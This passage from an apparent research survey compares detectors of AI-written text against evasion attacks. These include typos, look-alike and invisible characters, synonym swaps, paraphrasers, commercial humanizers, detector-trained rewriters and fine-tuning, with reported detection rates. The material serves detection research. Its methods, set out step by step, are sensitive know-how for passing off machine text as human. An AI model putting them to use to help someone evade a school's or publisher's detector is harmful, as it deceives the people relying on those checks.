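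*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open chat model, which gave the researchers full control over the generator. They tried temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, loosening the limits on which tokens the model could choose at each step up. Every detector did worse as the choices became more random. The researchers didn't test a temperature above 1 or a repetition penalty, the settings that did the most damage in the other studies.

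The detector RelPPR tracks how the scoring model's uncertainty changes from token to token. In machine text, predictable stretches tend to alternate with sudden peaks of uncertainty. RelPPR measures how far these peaks stand out from their surroundings, relative to the text's average uncertainty. It did better than all the other detectors at each of the three settings.

At the most random setting, Binoculars was already close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.52 on text that OLMo wrote in response to instructions. An attacker would have had little reason to change the settings. But this result depends heavily on the defender's choice of scoring models, which changed detection more than many attacks do. Wang, Rushing and colleagues got the 0.52 by pairing Binoculars with two small Qwen models. With Falcon 7B, the family that Binoculars normally uses, its AUROC on OLMo's text was 0.83, and with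 OLMo's own weights it was 0.92. RelPPR's AUROC instead fell from 0.89 with Qwen to 0.60 with Falcon 7B.

### Which settings closed providers still offer

When Wang, Feng and colleagues defined their limited attacker in 2024, customers of closed models could usually change at least some sampling settings. Attackers now have less control over these settings in several reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

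OpenAI restricts later models as well as GPT-5. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept temperature, top-p and requests for next-token scores only when the customer turns reasoning off, and otherwise return an error. The rules have confused developers, and one customer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, asks for a definitive table of which GPT-5 models accept which settings.

Other companies have similar limits, including Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 5. According to the developer documentation from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, customers can't change the temperature or top-p of its Kimi K2.6 model, and top-p is fixed at 0.95. Customers can override the default values on older K2 models. Other closed models, including Google's, may have different limits.

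Restrictions on sampling settings remove some of the most effective options for evading detection. In the tests on GPT-3.5 and on open models, penalties lowered detection more than any change that kept the temperature at or below 1. A customer who can't set a penalty must use the provider's setting. Fixed settings also help developers of trained detectors, who can collect training text generated with the same settings as everyone else's output.

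An attacker can still get around the restrictions by choosing another model. OpenAI's list of model names still includes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, although the company announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for the chat versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3. Moonshot has published the weights of models in the K2 family, which anyone with enough hardware can run with any setting. Little has changed for students who use ordinary chat windows, since these generally don't offer sampling controls. An attacker who wants less predictable text from a restricted model can also paraphrase its output, as TempParaphraser does to imitate a higher temperature.

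## How much editing and rewriting finished text reduces detection

Editing finished text requires no access to the generator, so a provider cannot limit it by hiding its model's weights and fixing its sampling settings.

### Changing characters

Probability-based detectors average over a text's tokens, so a few very unlikely tokens can raise the average substantially. Suppose a machine text has 120 tokens with an average surprise of 2.0, for a total of 240, while human texts average 2.4. If four single-letter typos each add 12, the total rises to 288 and the average to 2.4, matching human text. A few more typos would raise it above the human average.

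In Wang and colleagues' experiments, texts averaged about 120 tokens, and changing two to six characters, with typos or look-alike letters, pushed most of the detectors below chance. The type of typo made little difference. The table shows each detector's AUROC as a percentage of its AUROC on unaltered text. The first column is for texts with about 18 changed characters, and each of the other two is an average over all the attacks in a family and all the strengths tested.

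| Detector | About 18 typos | All editing attacks | All paraphrasing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 2.1 | 38.8 | 55.8 |
| LogRank | 2.6 | 41.8 | 58.4 |
| DetectGPT (10 copies, normalised) | 15.0 | 56.4 | 59.7 |
| OpenAI detector, large | 34.8 | 57.8 | 97.8 |
| SimpleAI | 111.6 | 108.1 | 97.5 |
| DeBERTa | 108.4 | 104.1 | 81.5 |
| Watermark | – | 99.9 | 97.2 |

SimpleAI and DeBERTa held up because the phrases and sentence structures that trained detectors rely on survive a few typos. OpenAI's detector is also trained, but it did badly. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because of its age, since it was already working on unfamiliar text. The watermark survived because every token carries part of the signal and the typos changed only a few tokens.

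The researchers also tried to repair DetectGPT by leaving the least likely tokens out of the calculation. Typos had lowered its AUROC from 0.852 to 0.274, and the repair raised it to 0.603. A full recovery was unlikely because human writing also contains unlikely tokens, which Guo and colleagues found to be the most useful for detection.

Shill and Nandi, in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested much heavier character edits, along with synonyms and paraphrases. They used the clean and attacked versions of 720 machine texts from RAID, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. The table shows the share of machine texts that five of their nine detectors caught.

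| Detector | No attack | Look-alike letters | Invisible characters | Extra spaces | Synonyms | Dipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 16% | 80% | 62% | 30% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 8% | 6% | 49% | 22% | 59% |
| Average log-probability | 21% | 11% | 95% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 16% | 21% |
| SimpleAI | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 19% |

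SimpleAI withstood every editing attack in Wang and colleagues' study but detected nothing after any of the three character attacks in RAID. The amount of editing probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues changed at most one character per word, which affected only a fifth of the tokens in their sample texts. RAID inserted invisible characters so densely that the altered texts shared essentially no three-character sequences with the originals, so a trained detector can't recognise the words or the phrases they form.

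Heavy editing can also make a text easier to flag. Inserting invisible characters raised the detection rate of the average log-probability detector from 21% to 95%, probably because the same character recurs so often that the scoring model starts to assign it a high probability. Inserting them has the same effect on human text, so the detector hasn't become any better at telling the two apart.

RAID's misspellings changed only about 1% of the words and lowered Binoculars' detection rate just from 74% to 72%. Wang and colleagues edited more heavily, making two to six edits per 120 tokens, and tested older detectors that lack Binoculars' correction for surprising subject matter.

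### Cleaning the text first

A detector's operator can undo most character attacks before scoring the text. Shill and Nandi deleted invisible characters, replaced 47 look-alike characters with the letters they imitate, collapsed repeated spaces and applied a standard Unicode procedure that turns variant characters into plain ones. They did not change the detection thresholds.

Cleaning exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters, and every detector returned to its normal detection rate on them. Depending on the detector, detection returned to 86–103% of its normal rate for look-alike letters and 90–100% for extra spaces. On a second collection, where the look-alike attack also swaps some words, recovery ranged from 16% to 91%.

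Applying Unicode's own list of look-alike characters, which has 1,861 relevant entries, altered 15% of the unattacked texts, against 3% for the short list. The Unicode list can turn a capital I into a lower-case l, for example. Four of the nine detectors then flagged more human writing than before.

An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can't tell whether it cleans its input. Invisible characters might therefore defeat one school's detector completely and have no effect on another's, even if both schools use the same model. Published results for these attacks also depend on whether the researchers cleaned the text.

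### Replacing words

Cleaning can't undo a synonym swap, because the new word is as ordinary as the old one. In RAID, the synonym attack replaces about a fifth of the words. It cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%, and the six other probability-based detectors each lost more than half of theirs. The attack affects machine text especially, because that text consists mostly of words that are probable under the scoring model, and almost any substitute is less probable.

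RADAR's detection rate fell from 24% to 16% and SimpleAI's from 23% to 17%. Shill and Nandi describe the trained classifiers as nearly unaffected, which fits the drop of less than 0.03 in the classifiers' AUROCs. But RADAR's detection rate fell by a third, and it was already low at this strict threshold.

Wang and colleagues compared word replacement with larger rewrites at equal BERTScore, so that the attacks preserved about the same amount of meaning. Replacing single words reduced detection more than rewriting sentences did, and brought the AUROC of some probability-based detectors close to zero. They explain that a swapped word causes a sharp local drop in probability, while a paraphrase causes a milder drop over a longer stretch of text.

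The quality of the result depends on where the synonyms come from. The dictionary that Wang and colleagues use ignores context, and in one of their samples it turned "At the same time, the number of people" into "At the same clock, the bit of people". Their language model takes the sentence into account, but its sample contains errors too. Shill and Nandi measured how similar in meaning their edited texts were to the originals, and found a similarity of 0.92 for synonym replacement and 0.87 for paraphrasing. Such scores are probably much less sensitive than a reader to errors like "the same clock".

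### Paraphrasing whole passages

Dipper, a paraphrasing model built to evade detectors, has separate controls for how much it changes the vocabulary and how much it reorders the text. Researchers in this field usually use it to test paraphrasing. Its success was widely reported in 2023, but it has since become a weaker attack.

In Shill and Nandi's RAID sample, one pass through Dipper lowered the detection rate of all nine detectors at a 1% false positive rate. Some lost most of their detection, but Binoculars only fell from 74% to 68%. The AUROC of five detectors rose, however, and Binoculars' went from 0.854 to 0.935. Both can happen because Dipper leaves its own signature on everything it rewrites, which makes the machine texts' scores more alike. RAID includes text from base models that Binoculars often ranks as human. Rewriting probably made those texts look more like machine writing,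 which raised the AUROC, while moving some of the most obvious machine texts below the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

On the second collection, written by older chat models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant, five of the nine detectors caught more text after Dipper rewrote it. Binoculars rose from 73% to 78%, for example, and RADAR from 41% to 55%.

Translating text into another language and back reduced detection far more on the same collection. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 73% to 9%, and the six other probability-based detectors caught 7% or less, but RADAR's rate hardly changed.

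Stronger paraphrasing doesn't always work better. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the AUROC of some trained detectors fell at first and then rose again as the paraphrase moved further from the original. This happened to DeBERTa with Dipper and to OpenAI's detectors with word replacement. Wang and colleagues suspect that the generator's traits fade as the rewriting model's traits build up, and that the text is hardest to detect somewhere in between.

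Dipper was also their only editing or paraphrasing attack that noticeably affected the watermark, because it replaces most of the tokens that carry the signal. Even so, the watermark kept 97% of its AUROC on average across the paraphrasing attacks. Milis and colleagues had more success against a different kind of watermark, but they used a much stricter threshold.

Paraphrasing can change what a text says. In a sample from Wang and colleagues, the original text reports that 37% of Americans get their news from newspapers and 23% from television. In Dipper's heavy rewrite, the newspaper figure later becomes 33%, and the 23% is attributed to "American View", which doesn't appear in the original.

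### Imitating a high temperature

Raising the generator's temperature makes text harder to detect but soon makes it unreadable, and some providers don't let users raise the temperature. *TempParaphraser* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to get the same effect by rewriting finished text. A small language model, trained to rewrite sentences in a more human style, produces several versions of each sentence at an ordinary temperature. The versions differ because an early difference in wording changes which words are likely later. The method then uses a detector to pick the most human-looking version of each sentence and joins the chosen sentences together.

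The theoretical argument rests on an inequality about entropy, the spread of a set of probabilities. If p₁ to p_N are the next-token probabilities in N versions, then

H(average of the p_i) ≥ average of H(p_i)

Suppose one version gives "grey" a probability of 0.9 and "overcast" 0.1, and another version reverses them. Each has an entropy of 0.33. Their average gives each word 0.5 and has an entropy of 0.69, so the two versions together are more varied than either one alone. A higher temperature would also have this effect.

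The reader sees only one version of a text, so producing several helps the attacker only to the extent that they can use a detector to choose among them. Most of the measured effect didn't depend on that choice. The table shows the average share of ChatGPT's answers that four public detectors caught. Similarity measures how much of the original's meaning remains.

| Attack | Detector used while rewriting? | Machine texts caught | Similarity |
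|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1% | – |
| Translation into German and back | No | 92.2% | 0.98 |
| Dipper, one pass | No | 83.4% | 0.94 |
| Dipper, repeated passes | No | 72.1% | 0.87 |
| Random words replaced from a dictionary | No | 64.0% | 0.99 |
| TempParaphraser, one version | No | 21.4% | 0.96 |
| TempParaphraser, best of seven versions | Yes | 13.6% | 0.96 |

Of the 82.5-point fall, 74.7 points came with a single version, and the inequality does not explain that part. The trained rewriter must account for most of the effect, since the same model evaded detection much less well without the special training. Temperature may also contribute, since Huang and colleagues set the rewriter's temperature somewhat above 1 in their main experiments.

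Using the single-version form requires no detector, so it fits the limited threat model. But the human sentences in its training data were filtered with a detector, and that detector was also one of the four in the test.

The shares in the table also depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5. SuperAnnotate's detector, the one used for filtering, caught 99.8% of the original texts and 13.7% of the rewritten ones, but its AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.943. It still ranked most rewritten texts above most human ones, so a lower threshold would catch many of them again. Lowering the threshold wouldn't work for Fast-DetectGPT, whose AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.643. Across seven detectors, the average AUROC fell from 0.912 to 0.689 with one rewritten version and to 0.622 with the best of seven versions.

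Thresholds may also help explain why translation barely reduced detection here but greatly reduced it in Shill and Nandi's second collection. Fast-DetectGPT caught 98.9% of the unaltered texts in this test and 65% in theirs. With texts that are easy to detect and a lenient threshold, a text can lose much of its score and still be flagged. The languages and translation systems may have differed too.

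Five people rated the readability of 300 texts from 1 to 5. The original machine texts averaged 4.47. Rewriting them with TempParaphraser lowered the average to 3.78, close to the 3.89 for human answers. The ratings didn't cover factual accuracy, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting one sentence at a time can weaken the connections between sentences.

Rewriting with TempParaphraser also cut the detection rate for a green-list watermark from 56% of marked answers to 1.7%. This was a weaker watermark test than the one by Wang and colleagues, because the detector had missed nearly half of the marked answers before rewriting.

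### Commercial rewriting tools

Few students would set up a research model, but many websites sell rewriting services, known in the industry as "humanizers". Detector developers collect output from these tools for training, and the tools' makers presumably adjust to new detectors, so test results go out of date quickly.

The leading commercial detectors are now very accurate on text that has not been rewritten. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite, Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent models. With only 200 human texts, though, a detector that flags 1% of human writing would have about a 13% chance of making no mistakes. The human texts in the test came from RAID, which is public, so the detectors' developers may have trained on them.

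*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,992 human and machine passages in six genres, from news to restaurant reviews. The machine passages came from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The study also tested machine passages rewritten with StealthGPT, a commercial tool. Pangram still missed few of them, but GPTZero and Originality.ai were both susceptible to the rewriting.

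They set thresholds in two ways. One maximised the gap between each detector's true and false positive rates. The other was a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate an institution will accept, which allows a fair comparison between detectors whose scores mean different things. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. It also stayed largely reliable on passages under 50 words, while the other two became unreliable. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers work, all three lost some accuracy at that length.

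A year later, a different commercial tool, Undetectable AI, got text past Pangram. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract in two ways and write a new one from the article. They then ran the results through Undetectable AI and scored them before and after. The table shows the share of AI-written or AI-polished abstracts that each detector missed at a threshold of 0.5.

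| Published | Detector | Missed before rewriting | Missed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Pangram 3.2 | 19.4% | 98.5% |
| 2013–2015 | GPTZero | 44.2% | 96.0% |
| 2023–2025 | Pangram 3.2 | 13.5% | 96.6% |
| 2023–2025 | GPTZero | 38.4% | 96.1% |

Before rewriting, most of the misses were polished abstracts. When Gemini wrote the abstract from scratch, Pangram missed under 3% and GPTZero about 15%. A different threshold would hardly have helped Pangram on the rewritten abstracts from 2023–2025, because its average score on them was only 0.03 to 0.04. Pangram failed much more completely than SuperAnnotate did against TempParaphraser, since SuperAnnotate still generally scored AI text above human text.

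Undetectable AI used fewer long words and fewer words from a standard academic vocabulary list, both of which are associated with higher detector scores. It also lengthened the texts from an average of 180 words to 229. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts still described the research correctly.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True*, found much more variation between tools. They used the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard, which runs 33 AI-written texts, including essays, marketing copy, business e-mails and news articles, through 11 commercial tools and scores the output with seven commercial detectors. The detectors' average estimated probability that a human wrote the rewritten text ranged from 0.13 for Undetectable AI to 0.96 for the highest-scoring tool. StealthGPT scored 0.60.

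That last result is hard to reconcile with the August study, and averaging over more detectors may not explain the difference. If Pangram and GPTZero were among the seven detectors, something else about the tests must have differed, because those two alone would have raised the average to about 0.27 if both had rated the output as human as Pangram did in August.

| | Jabarian and Imas | Karr and colleagues | Wang, Zhu and Chen |
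|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2025 | August 2026 | October 2026 data |
| Tools | StealthGPT | Undetectable AI | 11, including both |
| Texts | Six everyday genres, from under 50 words upwards | Academic abstracts, about 180 words | 33 essays, e-mails, articles and similar texts |
| Detectors | Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai | Pangram, GPTZero | Seven commercial detectors |
| Measure | Error rates at fitted thresholds and policy caps | Share missed at a threshold of 0.5 | Average probability of human authorship |
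| Result | Pangram robust, the others susceptible | Both missed at least 96% | 0.13 to 0.96, depending on the tool |

The results may differ because of the type of text. Karr and colleagues used a single configuration of Undetectable AI on formal scholarly prose, and the leaderboard may have used another on more casual writing. The detectors may also have been updated between August and October. Running the August abstracts through the October versions of the tool and the detectors would distinguish between these explanations.

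The results for Pangram conflict less. It held up against StealthGPT in 2025 and failed against Undetectable AI in 2026, and both can be true of the same detector. A test with one rewriting tool is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will do against another.

### What the vendors report

Companies that sell detectors publish their own tests and have an interest in the results. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), a paper by Pangram employees, studied 19 rewriting and paraphrasing tools. Many existing detectors missed the tools' output, but a detector trained on data that included rewritten text caught it. GPTZero reports catching over 90% of texts from every paraphrasing model it tried, more than Pangram and Originality.ai did, and shows an example that Pangram labelled human. GPTZero chose the texts and rewriting models for its own test, and Karr and colleagues' result for it was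 far worse.

Pangram's detector misses some rewritten text. Pangram says several of its internal models catch such text almost perfectly, but it doesn't release them because they also flag more human writing. This is plausible, because rewriting makes machine text more like human text, so a detector adjusted to catch it will tend to flag more human writing too. If so, a detector's failure against a rewriting tool partly reflects how its developer chose to balance missing machine text against wrongly flagging human text.

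General-purpose language models show the same trade-off when used as detectors. Karr and colleagues asked GPT-5 Nano to judge the abstracts, and rewriting with Undetectable AI barely affected its judgments. It missed only 20% to 31% of the rewritten texts, but it also flagged 47% of the original abstracts from 2013–2015, which predate such tools.

Wang, Zhu and Chen tried a similar approach with Jev, a model built to choose between stated options and give a probability for each, by asking it who had produced each text. The test used passages from US government agencies, AI-styled rewrites of them, and second rewrites of those by an open 12-billion-parameter rewriting model. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.94 on the AI-styled versions to 0.86 on the second rewrites. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified 24% of the human originals as AI.

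Binoculars instead rose from 0.54 to 0.65. Like Dipper, the open rewriting tool made text harder for one detector to catch and easier for another. But Binoculars was close to chance before the attack, so rewriting didn't help an attacker facing it and hurt only a little.

### What the rewriting costs

Meaning scores such as BERTScore can stay high when a name or a date changes, so Wang, Zhu and Chen checked such details directly. A program extracted the numbers, names and passages in quotation marks from each leaderboard text and looked for them in the rewritten versions. Twenty of the 33 texts contained at least one such item. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one item in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts.

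Most of the changes were to quoted passages, many of them sample phrases or terms that a rewriter could alter without making the text false. Between 11% and 58% of texts had a changed number or name. A second AI system audited a sample of 31 changes the program had flagged and agreed with the program on 26. The program can also miss errors. One tool turned advice to rest "2–3 days before the event" into "take it easy the day before", and the program didn't flag it because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

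WriteHuman, whose output the detectors rated most human, altered something in 13 of the 20 texts. Undetectable AI, whose output they rated least human, did so in 11. Across all 11 tools, those that evaded detection better tended to alter somewhat more facts, but with so few tools the link could be due to chance.

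## What attackers outside the limited model achieve

Tests of commercial rewriting tools can't show how much access to a detector helps an attacker, because the tools' makers may have used detectors to build them. Research papers describe the access their attacks assume, so readers can compare those attacks with plain paraphrasing. Access to a detector helps a great deal against that detector, but the benefit is uneven against others, and some rewriting makes text easier for them to catch.

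### Rewriters trained on a detector's answers

An attacker who can see a detector's scores can use reinforcement learning to train a rewriter. The rewriter produces several versions of a text, the detector scores them, and training makes the rewriter more likely to produce versions like those scored as most human. The attacker doesn't need the detector's gradient, and the trained rewriter can work without the detector.

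In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained an open 4-billion-parameter model to evade OpenAI's large GPT-2 detector and Fast-DetectGPT. They then tested its output on those two and on two detectors not used in training, Binoculars and a classifier that comes with the MAGE benchmark. The table shows the share of machine texts that each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Used to train StealthRL? | No attack | Plain paraphrase | Look-alike letters | StealthRL |
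|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detector, large | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MAGE classifier | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 13.6% | 8.9% |
| Average | | 45.0% | 28.4% | 3.4% | 2.4% |

Replacing letters with look-alikes requires no detector and worked almost as well as StealthRL. However, an operator can undo the replacements by cleaning the text, which would not undo a rewrite.

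A language model acting as judge rated the writing in StealthRL's rewrites 2.51 out of 5, against 3.78 for plain paraphrases. A second model scored whether the original and the rewrite each implied the other. The average score was 0.316 for StealthRL and 0.967 for plain paraphrases, so many of StealthRL's rewrites probably changed the meaning. Its training weighted evasion ten times as heavily as preserving meaning.

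Perplexity also rose, from 27 for the original texts to 149 for the rewrites. Binoculars' AUROC on the rewrites was 0.055, so the second threshold that Dubois and colleagues suggested for high temperatures would probably catch many of them.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to prevent this loss of meaning. Their method, DEPO, trains a rewriter to evade a detector while keeping the average BERTScore at or above a floor of 0.85. A weight λ controls how much meaning counts in training, and each step adjusts it:

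new λ = max(0, λ − η · (average BERTScore − 0.85))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. If the average drops to 0.80, λ rises and the next step puts more weight on meaning. If the average is above 0.85, λ falls and the next step puts more weight on evasion.

DEPO gives the cleanest estimate of what access to a detector adds, because its rewrites and the study's plain paraphrases had almost the same average BERTScore (0.857 and 0.854). At a 1% false positive rate, 96% of DEPO's rewrites evaded the MAGE classifier it trained against, compared with 28% of the plain paraphrases and 8% of the unedited texts. Without DEPO's similarity floor, evasion rose slightly further, but the average BERTScore fell to 0.798. Because the floor applies only to the average, individual rewrites can fall below it.

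In *MASH*, Gu, Li and Hu (2026) assume an attacker who can query the detector for scores or labels. They had language models rewrite human texts in a machine style, and trained a small model to turn the results back into the human originals. They then trained it further using the detector's verdicts on its own attempts. An optional last step polishes the wording with GPT-5 and keeps a change only if the detector still labels the text human, which requires more queries.

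MASH got 73% to 100% of machine texts past RoBERTa classifiers that the researchers trained, one for each of six kinds of writing. Dipper, which doesn't use the detector's output, got 0% to 57% past them, at similar BERTScores in most cases. The MASH rewriter has about 0.1 billion parameters, so its advantage came from using the detector's output rather than from its size.

### Commercial detectors

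Meng and colleagues tested the query-only version of GradEscape on two commercial detectors, Sapling and Scribbr. For each collection of texts, they built the substitute detector from 2,000 labels, which cost about $10 from Sapling. Scribbr had a free demonstration page.

| Detector | Collection | Passed as human before | Passed as human after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapling | Questions and answers | 0.0% | 44.8% |
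| Sapling | Encyclopedia introductions | 2.6% | 57.8% |
| Scribbr | Questions and answers | 1.8% | 78.5% |
| Scribbr | Academic writing | 0.8% | 65.8% |

The rewrites stayed close to the originals in wording, but their perplexity at least roughly doubled, and an automatic score of linguistic quality fell in all four tests. Meng and colleagues worked out that Sapling's detector was probably built on RoBERTa. They couldn't identify the model behind Scribbr's detector and used RoBERTa as the substitute there too, but the attack worked better on it than on Sapling's. Scribbr has since replaced that detector.

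Gu and colleagues also tested Scribbr and a detector from the company Writer. Averaged over six kinds of writing, 89% of MASH's rewrites got past Scribbr and 88% got past Writer. But Scribbr had caught only 34% to 54% of the unedited machine texts, so much of its failure was not due to the attack. Writer is the better test because it had caught about 77% of the unedited texts on average.

Results against these two detectors are weaker evidence than results against Pangram would be. Meng and colleagues chose collections on which both detectors worked well, and the detectors still missed about half or more of the rewritten texts. But neither study shows how an attack with this kind of access would do against the most accurate commercial detector.

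### Detectors the attacker hasn't seen

A rewriter that works against only one detector would be of little use to someone who doesn't know which one a school runs. Wang, Shen and colleagues trained DEPO only against the MAGE classifier, then tested it against five detectors on texts from the MAGE benchmark. The table shows the share of machine texts that passed as human at the study's thresholds.

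| Detector | Unedited | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE classifier | 1% | 3% | 2% | 73% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 32% | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 1% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 99% | 92% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 100% | 91% |

DEPO beat plain paraphrasing by 70 points on the detector it had trained against and by 10 to 18 points on the others. An attacker without a detector to train against could have achieved most of DEPO's result against Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, since both detectors missed about half of the unedited texts and three-quarters of the plain paraphrases.

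StealthRL's rewrites evaded both probability-based detectors, but RADAR detected them more easily than the unedited texts. RADAR also detected SICO's rewrites more easily than the originals. An attacker who tests a rewriter only on other detectors wouldn't find this out.

The detector an attack is trained against largely determines which detectors it evades. Wang, Shen and colleagues trained a second version of DEPO against RADAR and compared it with the first on RAID's texts. With the second version, the share of texts that passed RADAR rose from 65% to 95%, but the share that passed the MAGE classifier fell from 86% to 19%.

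Gu and colleagues found that rewriters trained against a classifier also got past Binoculars, while rewriters trained against Binoculars failed against classifiers. They suggest that fooling a classifier requires a thorough change of style, which also brings the text's statistics into the human range. If so, an attacker who doesn't know which kind of detector will be used should train against a classifier. The rewriters also failed almost completely when the subject matter changed to or from news reports, so guessing the right kind of detector isn't enough.

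### Control over the next token

Attackers with decoding access can change the generator's output while it is writing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing the Machine*, use a small model to steer a large one. They first train the small model to evade Fast-DetectGPT. As the large model writes, they add the change that this training made in the small model's predictions to the large model's own scores:

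new score(k) = log p_large(k) + α · (log p_tuned(k) − log p_untuned(k))

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, and α controls how strongly the small model's training shifts them. Suppose the large model gives "grey" a probability of 0.7 and "overcast" 0.3. In the small model, training moved "grey" from 0.6 to 0.4 and "overcast" from 0.4 to 0.6. With α at 1, the large model's probabilities become about 0.51 and 0.49. With α at 0.5, they become about 0.61 and 0.39.

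The method requires the large model's scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, so it doesn't work through the interfaces of the closed models that motivated the limited attacker. The researchers used open models, whose owners could also train them directly. Preparing the attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 14 hours with a small model, compared with 51 hours with Llama 3 itself, but writing a passage then took 47 seconds instead of 28.

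The results depended heavily on the generator. Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.305 on text from Mixtral, but only from 0.999 to 0.860 on text from Llama 3. The paper's abstract gives an average AUROC drop of 70.4%, but that figure is only for Fast-DetectGPT on Mixtral's text. On Llama 3's text, the same detector's AUROC fell 22%. The attack was trained only against Fast-DetectGPT but lowered every other detector's AUROC too, which is good evidence of transfer among probability-based detectors. The only trained detectors in the test were two from OpenAI, dating from 2019. The researchers limited how far two automatic quality scores could fall, but did not base that limit on human readers' judgments.

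Zhou, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *EASE*, need no detector at all. Their attacker runs the generator and can change its next-token scores, as a company that deploys an open model could. At each step, the method measures how certain the generator is:

γ = max(0, 1 − H / log k)

H is the entropy of the k most likely tokens. If all k are equally likely, γ is 0 and EASE changes nothing. If one token has nearly all the probability, γ is close to 1, and EASE raises the temperature and shifts the scores to make other tokens more likely.

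At a 1% false positive rate, five detectors caught an average of 65.5% of the text from Qwen3-8B, an open model. EASE lowered that average to 33.9%. On eight other detectors, it lowered the average from 42.5% to 20.3%. EASE more than halved a large RoBERTa classifier's detection rate on the same model's text, whereas paraphrasing raised it.

Decoding access may matter less here than the design suggests. When the researchers applied the changes at full strength at every step, regardless of certainty, the five detectors still caught only 36.1%. When they shifted the scores but left the temperature alone, the detectors caught 48.7%. Much of the effect therefore came from a higher temperature, which some sampling settings also allow.

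EASE raised perplexity from 4.2 to 7.8. Overlap with the original human continuations changed little, but overlap doesn't measure accuracy. The method interferes most where the generator is most certain, including on names, dates and other facts with only one right answer.

### Fine-tuned versions of closed models

Customers who can fine-tune a closed model don't need its weights or next-token scores. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting using the same detectors. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were first prompted with instructions and examples to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of those authors, one author at a time.

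| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Pangram | 97% | 3% |
| Flagged by GPTZero | 91% | 0% |
| Readers with writing degrees, on quality | Preferred the human passage | Preferred the AI passage |
| General readers, on quality | Preferred the AI passage | Preferred the AI passage more strongly |

The human passages came from writers with graduate degrees in creative writing, and neither detector flagged any of them at the threshold used. Fine-tuning both improved the writing and helped it evade detection, whereas the rewriting attacks usually achieved one at the expense of the other. The researchers did not use a detector during training. They attribute part of the readers' change of mind to the loss of typical AI habits such as clichés.

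Fine-tuning a model and generating enough text for a 100,000-word book cost a median of $81 per author. Larger training collections didn't produce better-liked passages, so an attacker may not need an author's entire work. But the researchers fine-tuned only one of the three companies' models, and a provider can stop selling fine-tuning, just as some have removed sampling settings.

Ameen and colleagues got Gemini's imitations past QuillBot's detector. Chakrabarty and colleagues also prompted models to imitate named authors, but Pangram caught nearly all of those passages. Although the two studies used different models and tasks, a weakness in QuillBot's detector more likely explains why Gemini's imitations passed.

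Fine-tuning may not hide a school essay as well as it hides literary prose. *When Detection Fails* (2025) gives some evidence that it also works on a very different kind of writing, social media posts. When the generators were fine-tuned, GPTZero did no better than guessing, and Binoculars, the best of the other ready-made detectors, reached 61% accuracy. But such posts are short, and the study found ready-made detectors inadequate for them in general.

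### Open-weight models

The limited threat model is based on the premise that the best generators are closed. But an open model can be useful for evasion without matching the best closed one, as long as it writes well enough for the task or supplies the wording while a stronger model supplies the ideas.

Base models are especially useful to such an attacker because commercial detectors rarely recognise their text. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the first sentence of a human text and let it continue. On average, GPTZero rated the base model's continuations 96.7% likely to be human, and Pangram rated them 98.8% likely. The figures for the instruction-tuned version were 30.3% and 17.1%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* found that the most accurate detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, also responded most strongly to the difference between base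 and chat models. A detector that is accurate on chatbot text may therefore still miss text from a base model.

A base model can't easily follow instructions, so Xu and colleagues lightly trained base models to paraphrase and ran each text through them repeatedly. The training used pairs of human texts and AI paraphrases but no detector. Each round made the text look more human to GPTZero and Pangram but moved it further from the original meaning. In one printed example, Pangram's estimate was 0% human after a single round.

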